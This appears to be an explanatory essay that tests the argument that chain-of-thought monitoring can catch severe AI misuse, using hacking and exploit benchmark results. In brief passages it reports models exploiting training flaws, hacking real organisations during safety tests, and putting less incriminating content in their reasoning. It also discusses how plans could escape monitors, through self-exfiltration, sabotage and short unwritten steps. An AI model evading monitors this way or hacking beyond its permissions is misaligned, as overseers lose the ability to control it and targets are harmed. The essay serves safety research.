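# Cyberattack and Weight-Exfiltration Tests as Evidence of How Much Planning Severe AI Misuse Needs

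## The argument that severe misuse will need extended reasoning

Developers of large AI systems, and some governments, test those systems for dangerous abilities, including breaking into computer networks and copying themselves onto machines outside their developers' control. The results also bear on how much planning such harms take. This matters because today's AI systems do much of their planning in writing, which a person or a program can read. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper from July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that the worst harms will probably need long reasoning and that long reasoning has to go into text, so overseers may be able to catch a dangerous plan before the system acts on it.

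The systems in question are language models, which take in text as a string of tokens, often words or parts of words, and compute how probable each possible next token is. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. To generate text, a program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, with or without the developer's approval. Weight exfiltration means copying the weights out of the developer's systems without permission, whether a person or the model itself does the copying.

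A model can also write text to itself, called its chain of thought, while working towards an answer or an action. Researchers first obtained it by asking models to think out loud, which improved their results. Developers then built reasoning models, which they train to write a long chain of thought before answering or acting. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and is rewarded for those that end well. Korbak and colleagues point out that this changes how useful the chain of thought is as evidence. An ordinary model has learned to make all its output look helpful and harmless, including any reasoning a user asks for. The basic form of training for reasoning models scores only the result, so the chain of thought can contain things that would have lowered the model's reward in an answer, such as an intention to cheat.

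An agent is a model that takes actions in a loop. The American and British AI safety institutes, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), described a typical one when they jointly tested an Anthropic model. A controlling program sends the model the task description, a list of software tools and a record of the results so far. The model usually writes some reasoning and ends with a proposed action. The program turns the proposal into a command, runs it on a sealed-off virtual computer and adds the result to the record. This loop repeats until the model reaches the goal or runs out of time.

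These tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. Testers therefore try to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation, by writing suitable prompts, supplying tools and a token budget, and allowing repeated tries. For many tasks, US AISI and UK AISI counted a success if the agent completed the task at least once in ten attempts, reasoning that a user who can easily check the outcome can try again.

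### Four premises

The position paper has 41 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK institute and other companies and research groups, writing as individuals. They recommend research into chain-of-thought monitors, which are automated systems that read a model's reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flag anything suspicious so that the developer can block the action, replace it or look more closely. Their argument for expecting these monitors to work against the most severe harms rests on the following premises.

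1. The severity premise: the more severe risks from AI typically require advanced capabilities.
2. The inability premise: even with no safeguards in place, the AI systems of mid-2025 were unlikely to be able to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack, or to exfiltrate their own weights unnoticed.
3. The planning premise: once systems can do these things, they will likely be using sophisticated planning and reasoning.
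4. The architecture premise: in a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning must pass through the chain of thought.

It roughly follows that a system able to cause the worst harms will have to put some of its planning into text that a monitor can read, though the looseness of this inference is the argument's main difficulty.

The severity premise does modest work. It narrows attention to harms that a weak system could not cause, and its "typically" allows for exceptions.

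The inability premise is the one that rests on tests of models, and four works are cited for it. Two concern cyberattack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) ran a Google model through a set of hacking challenges, and the joint test by US AISI and UK AISI used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was already nine months old when the argument appeared. The other two concern exfiltration. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tests autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to obtain resources, copy itself to new computers and keep itself running without human help. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) bears on the word "unnoticed". With the phrase about safeguards, the claim was that the models lacked the skill, which is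 stronger than claiming that refusals and filters were holding them back.

The planning premise has no citation. It is a forecast about what capable systems will be using when they can cause these harms. The conclusion needs the stronger claim that the harm cannot happen without that planning, since a system might plan at length even when less planning would have been enough. Testers' descriptions of their own work give some support to the stronger claim. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that each of its cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through from start to objective, "requires sustained planning and execution capability". But this is the designers' description of the task. Showing that it is true of models would require taking away their written reasoning and testing whether they still reach the objective.

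The architecture premise comes from how a Transformer passes information. Within one run, results move only from earlier layers to later ones, and a late result can reach the early layers again only through a token the model has written. This limits how many dependent steps fit into a single run. Korbak and colleagues add a looser claim: "By default, humans can understand this chain of thought." They call the two claims together the externalized reasoning property, and they say it holds for "sufficiently difficult" tasks.

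In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the paper, Korbak defines a task as sufficiently difficult when the agent could not complete it without a chain of thought. By that definition, it is trivially true that models must write down their reasoning for such tasks. The architecture guarantees that some tasks of this kind exist, but it does not determine whether breaking into a network or stealing weights is among them. The claim that they are depends on the planning premise, which has no citation.

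An agent can carry a long plan forward partly through its actions, because its commands are also tokens and it sees their results at every turn. An overseer who relied on this argument would therefore have to monitor the agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal what a model is trying to do. The model may be unable to complete the task without writing down its reasoning (necessity), or it may tend to write it down even when it doesn't need to (propensity).

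When a harm requires written reasoning and the model's text contains none about it, an overseer has good grounds for thinking that the model did not plan the harm. But if the model writes out its reasoning only from habit, it could have planned the harm without writing the plan down. Similarly, most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, but they can remember a three-item shopping list even if they usually write one. The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that monitoring in such cases can catch some misbehaviour but is not strong evidence of safety, and it warns against a false sense of security.

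The habit is still useful. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks, or that fell for malicious instructions on a website, have often said so outright in their reasoning, which is how monitors caught them. But the habit can fade. Korbak and colleagues mention that a model could become aware that someone is reading, or that a developer could penalise long chains of thought to save money and so teach the model to skip steps. They also concede that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far came from necessity and how much from propensity. If it was mostly propensity, the track record is weak evidence of how monitors would do against a model with a reason to keep quiet.

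OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model had more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The company thought the resulting risk might be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. If OpenAI is right, the protection from chain-of-thought monitoring depends on models needing to write out their reasoning on harder tasks, so it becomes urgent to know which harms need a lot of reasoning and which need only a little.

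Korbak and colleagues wrote that it is still unsettled whether the gravest harms require hard reasoning. They thought many of the worst ones probably do, especially those in which a system must plan ahead and avoid detection, such as self-exfiltration and sabotage. But they did not expect this to be true of every dangerous action, and they expected exceptions to matter more as people give AI systems more high-stakes work. The difficulty of causing a harm depends on the obstacles in the system's way, and an organisation that grants broad access removes many of them. For example, if a company authorises an agent to delete its customer records, including the backups, the agent can destroy them with a single command and hardly any reasoning.

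### Two thresholds

People discussing this subject often say that a model has crossed a threshold, which can mean two things that are easy to confuse. The harm threshold is the lowest level of ability at which a model can cause a given harm using everything it has, including chain of thought (CoT). Developers try to mark it in advance with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say stronger safeguards are required. The no-CoT threshold is the most reasoning a model can do without writing any of it down.

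A hypothetical case shows how they interact. Suppose that causing some harm takes forty decisions in a row, each depending on the one before, and that testers could count how many such decisions a model can make without writing out its reasoning and how many it can make when it does. Real reasoning does not divide neatly into countable decisions, but the logic does not depend on that.

| Invented model | Decisions without writing | Decisions with writing | The forty-decision harm |
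|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 25 | Out of reach |
| B | 10 | 300 | Possible, but only with written reasoning |
| C | 60 | 2,000 | Possible with nothing written |

The argument from necessity applies only to model B. Suppose a harm requires *D* dependent decisions, and a model can make *S* of them without written reasoning and *T* of them with it. The argument works only when *S* < *D* ≤ *T*. If *D* > *T*, the model cannot cause the harm, so there is nothing to catch. If *D* ≤ *S*, the model can cause the harm without leaving a trace of the plan in its reasoning.

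Model B is also safe only with respect to this harm, and it can silently carry out one that takes eight decisions. *D* can shrink even if the model stays the same, because a poorly defended target or generous access leaves fewer decisions to make. Growth in *T* does not weaken the argument, since a monitor would still have the plan to read even if a model became a thousand times better at written planning. The argument fails if *S* catches up with *D*. Korbak and colleagues also anticipated this, writing that fewer tasks will have the externalized reasoning property as models manage more complex reasoning internally.

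The case also shows what the inability premise contributed in 2025. A model that fails at a harm with its chain of thought will presumably fail without it too. So long as the best models were like model A, one set of tests covered both conditions, and nobody urgently needed to know how much a model could do without a chain of thought. A model that passes the tests could be like B or like C, and an ordinary capability evaluation cannot distinguish them because it lets the model write as much as it likes. Evaluators have to measure the no-CoT threshold separately and compare it with what the harm requires. In October 2025, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* called for methods to find out which dangerous capabilities models have without their chain of thought.

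The strongest models have now passed the cyberattack tests. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, on every completed run. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which limits what can be concluded about the public versions but makes the result the right comparison for the inability premise, which was about models without safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) raises a more serious reservation, that no security team was watching the simulated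 network and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Other evidence does not depend on that simulation. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra, if it has suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks, with no need for step-by-step human direction. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both seen their models hack into real organisations during safety tests. None of this measures whether a model could copy out its own weights unnoticed. But the inability premise was that models could neither do that nor carry out cyberattacks, so the evidence on cyberattacks is enough to show that the premise no longer describes the strongest models.

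## Tests on single hacking tasks

The simplest test of hacking ability gives a model one self-contained problem. Most of these problems are capture-the-flag challenges, a format from competitions between human hackers. The testers hide a flag, usually a random string of characters, in a target system, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve it. A program checks the model's answer against the real flag, so nobody has to grade the attempt.

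Models get little help in these tests. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) ran tests together, UK AISI's usual prompt gave the model an address and asked it to find the flag there. The model could use common security software. Testers also have to decide when to stop an attempt, and various teams have set the limit at 30 commands, 100 messages, 300 turns, two hours or 2.5 million tokens. A model can therefore fail a task it is able to do because it reaches the limit first.

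Testers often report Pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, as well as Pass@10, the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts. If attempts were independent, a model with a chance *p* of success would succeed at least once in *n* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so a one-in-ten chance would become 65% over ten attempts. Real results differ a lot from this. When US AISI and UK AISI tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on a set of forty challenges in December 2024, it succeeded in 34.5% of single attempts and solved 45% of the challenges at least once. It solved 18 challenges, with a success rate of about three in four on those, and failed the other 22 every time.

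Two common measures of a task's difficulty are the experience a person would need and the time people take to solve it. UK AISI's reviewers rated tasks by experience: a technical non-expert (such as a software engineer), an apprentice with one to three years in cybersecurity, a practitioner with three to ten, or an expert. The forty challenges that o1 attempted come from Cybench, a public collection drawn from four competitions, and each is listed with the time that passed before the first human team solved it, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. These times are rough because a team may have spent part of that time on other challenges.

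UK AISI, now called the AI Security Institute, later timed experts on over a third of its own tasks and asked experts to estimate times for the rest. With a completion time for each task, testers can fit a curve to a model's success rate as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows it succeeding half the time. Some testers use a stricter version that requires success 80% of the time.

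### The two tests behind the 2025 premise

The two works that Korbak and colleagues cited on cyberattack both consisted mainly of capture-the-flag challenges.

Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied how AI affects an attacker's costs. They started from the Cyberattack Chain, in which the defence company Lockheed Martin divides an attack into seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious code), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives, such as stealing data. Some phases have traditionally taken months of expert work, which limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. They argued that the main danger of AI is that it could make those phases cheap.

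They proposed tracking how much AI helps attackers in the way statisticians track inflation. Analysts would put together a "basket" of typical attacks, identify the phases that require the most time or expertise, and measure how far a model reduces those requirements. To fill the basket, the team analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven kinds of attack, including phishing and malware.

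Rodriguez and colleagues gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges from the company Pattern Labs. It solved 11 of them: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It did best on operational security (avoiding detection and attribution), with a 40% success rate, compared with only about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers suggested that the operational security tasks depended less on long runs of perfectly correct syntax. They concluded that the model could help attackers work faster and at a larger scale, but could not give them breakthrough capabilities.

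That was a fair reading of the scores, but the model had only 30 commands per challenge, which is tight for anything with several stages, and it was a fast general-purpose model that Google had not trained to reason at length. The published results are also success rates, so how much the model would save an attacker can only be inferred from them.

The second work was US AISI and UK AISI's joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. In ten attempts per task, the model solved 90% of the 29 non-expert tasks and 36% of the 14 apprentice-level tasks at least once. Every model UK AISI tried failed three tasks rated practitioner level or above. US AISI ran Cybench with a limit of 100 messages per attempt, and the model solved 32.5% of the tasks. US AISI also tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which solved 35%, a difference smaller than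 the measurement error.

UK AISI rated some of its tasks for attack planning and for carrying out attacks with many steps. Sonnet solved about 70% of these at the non-expert level and none of the eight at higher levels. The institute drew no strong conclusion because it had not designed the tasks to cover those skills properly.

Its follow-up probing is more informative about planning. Staff gave the model hints or corrections on three tasks it had failed, to find out how much help it needed. On the first task, the model kept finding two of the three weaknesses but could not use the most important one, even with extra hints. On the second, it could not write a working attack even after staff gave it the right strategy and a skeleton of the code. On the third, it drew up a correct plan once it had understood the task but failed to carry it out. Three tasks are very few, but in each case the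 model still failed when it had a sound plan or a good hint, so better planning alone would not have been enough.

The two works supported the inability premise, at least for the models they tested. Neither had a reasoning model as its main subject, but the later test of o1 suggests that testing one would not have changed the conclusion. Although o1 did better on Cybench than any of the four models US AISI compared it with, none of the five solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. On UK AISI's non-expert tasks, o1 scored 79%, below Sonnet's 90%. But neither work established that the models failed because they could not plan.

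### The growth in task length

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, put the time horizon for cyber tasks at under ten minutes in early 2023 and over an hour by mid-2025. The institute estimated that the time horizon was doubling roughly every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time. Success on apprentice-level tasks had risen from under 9% in late 2023 to 50%. In 2025 the institute tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which typically requires ten years of experience.

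By February 2026, the AI Security Institute had cut its estimate of the horizon's doubling time from eight months to 4.7. At the new rate, the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the old one. The new estimate uses data starting in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while the trends report's data go back to early 2023. The new estimate also uses the stricter 80% horizon, although the institute had previously found the same eight-month doubling time at both levels of reliability. It is based on few models, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out.

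The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a similar result from a separate group, the firm Lyptus Research. Lyptus worked with ten professional security experts and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. In its study, the best models of early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks of about three hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the institute's trend of a 4.7-month doubling would predict. The institute could not say whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it could no longer use its tests to find out. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The institute allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because without the cap the models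 succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon.

Open-weight models, which anybody can download, are not far behind closed ones. UK AISI found that the most capable open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, performed about as well on single cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. This limits chain-of-thought monitoring, because a developer can only monitor the copies of a model that it runs itself.

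### From puzzles to working exploits

Tests on which models score near the maximum also hide differences between them. The research group Epoch AI pointed out that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were almost saturated, so it was hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. An exploit is an attack that uses a particular flaw in software. An attacker who has found a flaw, or even crashed a program with it, still has to turn it into something useful, such as a way to run their own code on the machine. Two benchmarks released in May 2026 test this step on real software flaws that developers had already fixed.

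*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks drawn from ordinary applications, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it and a running copy of the target. It has two hours to write an exploit that retrieves a flag it could not otherwise reach. The attempt counts only if a second AI agent reviews it and confirms that the first agent used the flaw it was given, not an easier way in.

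Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which 157 passed this check, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 passed. In most of the other cases, the model had found and used a different flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had 15 successes. These figures are for targets with standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched the defences on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 again and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120.

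Low scores on ExploitGym are hard to interpret because a model can fail by giving up. Claude Opus 4.7 had seven successes, fewer than the older Opus 4.6. In its recorded attempts, it often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was impossible to exploit. It may sometimes have been right. Wang and colleagues don't have confirmed solutions for all the tasks, so nobody knows the highest possible score.

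The other benchmark is smaller and grades partial progress. Lee (2026), in *ExploitBench*, took 41 flaws in V8 and split the work of exploiting them into 16 separately checked capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. The defences stay on, but the model gets the patch that fixed the flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that each model has 300 turns per attempt and that a program scores the result without any human or AI judge. All the models they report on could trigger the flaws, but under the standard setup only Mythos Preview reached full control, which it did for 21 of the 41.

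That lead did not last long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch announcement for the model, gives these scores for models running without production safeguards or with reduced ones:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |

In May, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 ExploitGym tasks, or 17.5% of the total. This result is only loosely comparable with the later figures because OpenAI ran its own two models with no time limit, though it says the models are fast enough for this to make little difference.

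A model with a perfect score on old flaws may have read about them in training, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that came to light between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%. Memory may explain part of the drop, but so may the scoring, because the new set counts only full code execution and some of its flaws may not allow that. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it cannot have remembered from training. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that became public only after the models' training data ended, and Mythos Preview succeeded at all of them.

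### Knowledge, persistence and planning

These results show that the strongest models can do single tasks that would take an expert many hours, but this doesn't mean the models do many hours' worth of planning, because expert time also includes other work. A task might take a person four hours because it requires forty decisions that each build on the last, or because the person has never seen the file format before and has to read the manual. A model that absorbed the manual in training can skip most of the work in the second case. The AI Security Institute warns that models easily complete some tasks that people find hard and struggle with others that people do quickly.

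One way to tell whether a model lacks a piece of knowledge or has to work something out at length is to give it the same task with different limits on how much work it can do. Raising the limit should help with long reasoning but not much with missing knowledge. Several teams have published comparisons of roughly this kind.

The earliest result comes from the o1 test, in which US AISI plotted success on Cybench against the number of messages allowed. With few messages, o1 did no better than the best older model. As the limit rose towards 100, the older models levelled off while o1 kept solving new challenges. The three challenges that only o1 solved were all in cryptography, where patient derivation probably helps, though three is a small sample.

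ExploitGym shows this more clearly. Wang and colleagues gave two models six hours per task instead of two. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within the first half hour and then made almost no progress. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours, with no clear plateau. The AI Security Institute saw something similar with GPT-5.5, which solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the token cap, and the sixth every time without it. OpenAI notes that the 300-turn limit partly explains GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% score on the recent V8 flaws. The model scored 11.5% in runs at similar settings that hit the limits less often.

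So more time helps strong models and does little for weak ones. Wang and colleagues take Mythos Preview's curve as a sign of "extended, coherent reasoning over many sequential steps". They may be right, but trial and error would produce the same curve. An agent that tries two hundred variations and reads the error message after each one also needs hours, but never has to think more than a step or two ahead. The paper's averages at least partly support this second explanation. Mythos Preview's successful runs took about 55 minutes and 225 calls to the model, or one call every 15 seconds, including the time its commands took to run. That looks more like a long series of short steps than a few long deliberations. A monitor reading such a run might find the plan spread over hundreds of turns, with very little of it in any one turn.

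ExploitBench comes closest of these tests to counting dependent steps, because its stages build on each other. A model generally cannot take control of the program before it has gained some control over the program's memory, so full control requires several successive steps, each dependent on earlier ones. But the stages are results in the target program, and the model can see and reuse each one once it has achieved it. It does not have to keep track of the whole sequence internally or write it out in advance.

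Token counts cannot show how much reasoning a task needs either, because they depend heavily on the software around the model. After two weeks of work on an agent's prompts and tools, UK AISI reached the same 25% success rate on a set of cyber tasks with about 13% of the tokens the earlier version had used.

The amount of writing that goes into an exploit also depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra beat Sol on ExploitGym with substantially fewer output tokens, a count that includes written reasoning, and beat it on the recent V8 flaws with far fewer. OpenAI lists Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps as one reason its reasoning is harder to monitor. The chain of thought was left on in all of these comparisons, so they do not show how little writing an exploit can take.

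## Tests on whole simulated networks

A single hacking task ends when the model finds the flag, but an attacker inside a company's network has to learn which machines are there, guess which of them leads towards the goal, and use what they get from one machine to reach the next. A whole operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a scoring method from Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks.

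A cyber range tests whether a model can do this. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by Epoch AI, describes the weaknesses of a range's computers as a chain that the agent has to find and follow by itself.

Length alone makes a chain of steps much harder to complete than any one step. If a model gets through each step with probability *p* and has only one try at each, it completes all *n* steps with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. A model that succeeds at 90% of single steps would complete a chain of 32 about 3% of the time, compared with 19% at 95% per step and 52% at 98%. The formula is only a rough guide, because real agents can retry and some steps are harder than others, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability can look like a sudden leap in ability on a range.

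Long attacks also expose mistakes that short tasks don't. Irregular built *CyScenarioBench*, a set of whole-attack scenarios, because it found that models commonly did well on separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but failed when they had to put the steps in order, follow a branching operation or fix errors they had caused. The scores collected by Epoch AI, which count only fully completed runs, were still low in mid-2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7%, Claude Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. By then, Mythos Preview was close to the maximum score on many single tasks.

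An agent that hits a dead end has to drop its plan, and it helps to remember why, but a long run produces more text than a model can take in at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs on one of the institute's ranges that handled this with context compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with shorter text. Anything the model still needs from the early hours of the attack must then be stored outside the model, in the shortened record, a saved file or the changes it has made to the network. This gives the architecture premise some extra support for long attacks, but only for what the model carries forward over hours. A model could still work out any single move without writing down its reasons.

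### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared seven language models on two simulated networks it had commissioned for the purpose. The larger one, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower, the other network, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access to them.

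Twenty hours over 32 steps averages less than 40 minutes a step. By mid-2025 the best models could complete single cyber tasks of more than an hour about half the time. Models with almost no chance of finishing the range could therefore probably complete many of its steps.

The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, forty times its limit for single tasks. Its April 2026 chart of progress on The Last Ones covers nine models, and it limited only the two oldest, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, to 10 million tokens. For four of the others, the curve beyond 10 million tokens is based on five runs each.

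Models got further with the larger budget. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model before Mythos Preview, completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was still improving when it reached the token limit, so the AI Security Institute expects it would have got further with more tokens. In a later post, the institute added that recent models gain disproportionately from higher limits. GPT-4o, by contrast, stopped improving long before 10 million tokens, according to Epoch AI. An attacker with a recent model can therefore get better results just by paying for a longer run.

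As with single tasks, the gain could come from sustained reasoning or from more tries at whichever step has blocked the model. Testers could separate these by saving the network at the point where a run stalled and letting fresh copies of the model, with no memory of the earlier work, make many short attempts from there. If the fresh copies did as well as a single long run, memory and planning had added little. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the think tank RAND, describes a similar case in which one model used the progress that a different model had already made on a system, which saved time and money. The second model did not need the first one's plan, because much of the useful work had already been done on the compromised system.

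Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18 steps each, not far above Opus 4.6's average. Most of its lead over Opus 4.6 therefore came from the three complete runs. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on that range's ordinary office IT, so the failure shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

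The institute then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and the institute later gave the figure as 3 of 10. Ten runs are too few to rank models that are close together, because two models that each have a 45% success rate would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer version had improved, since no model had completed that test before.

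Neither range had active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics thought this was exaggerated, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and had not caused a catastrophe when released. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and reached a mixed conclusion.

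Its results on exploiting known flaws supported Anthropic's position. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including the institute's ranges, into a single index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (one to five months). Some of the disagreement came from a mix-up between versions. Several comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. The range results fit this explanation. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the first version the institute tested and half as well as the newer one.

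Epoch AI was more doubtful about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic started a project to give companies access to the model. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage to that project, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on running it. The startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. On curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and in judging better which flaws were serious.

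Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the chance that they had been at 50/50. Against the charge of hype, he argued that the less impressive benchmarks critics cited were not designed to measure the abilities that mattered. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, thought the model probably showed a dangerous threshold effect and was not hype.

Fox's view is compatible with Epoch AI's. An attack that requires both finding and exploiting a flaw fails if the attacker can do only one. If earlier models were already good at finding flaws, a model that improved mainly at exploiting them could suddenly complete attacks that its predecessors could not. Epoch AI later called Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol very large leaps over the previous trend. But fairly ordinary gains in reliability at each step of a 32-step attack would be enough to cause a leap in completed attacks, even without a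 leap in planning.

The Last Ones could not resolve the question about finding flaws because its builders had included a weak route for the model to find. The institute's next range had no such route.

### Zero Energy

By the summer of 2026, models across the field were becoming too capable for tests of this kind. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quoted a warning from Stanford University that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

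Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a network in three separate parts (corporate, management and research), with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and automated malware protection. The testers gave the models no login credentials and told them only to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models could find an attack path on their own in a network "with no intentionally planted route to compromise."

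The institute published the results on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the test, but Thesis9 points out that this compares making a test with passing it. The comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would take.

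Twelve successes in twelve attempts do not prove that a model will always succeed, because a model that solved the range 78% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Even so, the success rate is much higher than in April, when Mythos Preview solved an easier range, with a planted route, in fewer than a third of its attempts.

The institute listed many limits besides the disabled safeguards. The automated protection was running, but there was no security team or other incident response, so no one would lock out a model that set off an alarm. The testers had also switched off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines had only the security updates available before September 2026.

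The most awkward limit was a mistake in the network's routing configuration, which gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended and let them skip the machines facing the outside world. They still had no credentials, but they were in a similar position to an attacker who already has a foothold. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the model had also started inside the network. The institute's published range results therefore contain no clear case of a model getting in from outside, although headlines about Zero Energy often described a break-in.

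Other features of the test make it harder to tell whether the result overstates or understates what models can do. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, so a model had less to search through than in a real company, but also fewer careless mistakes to exploit. The model also could not look anything up because it had no internet access. The institute thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could each improve the results, and that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

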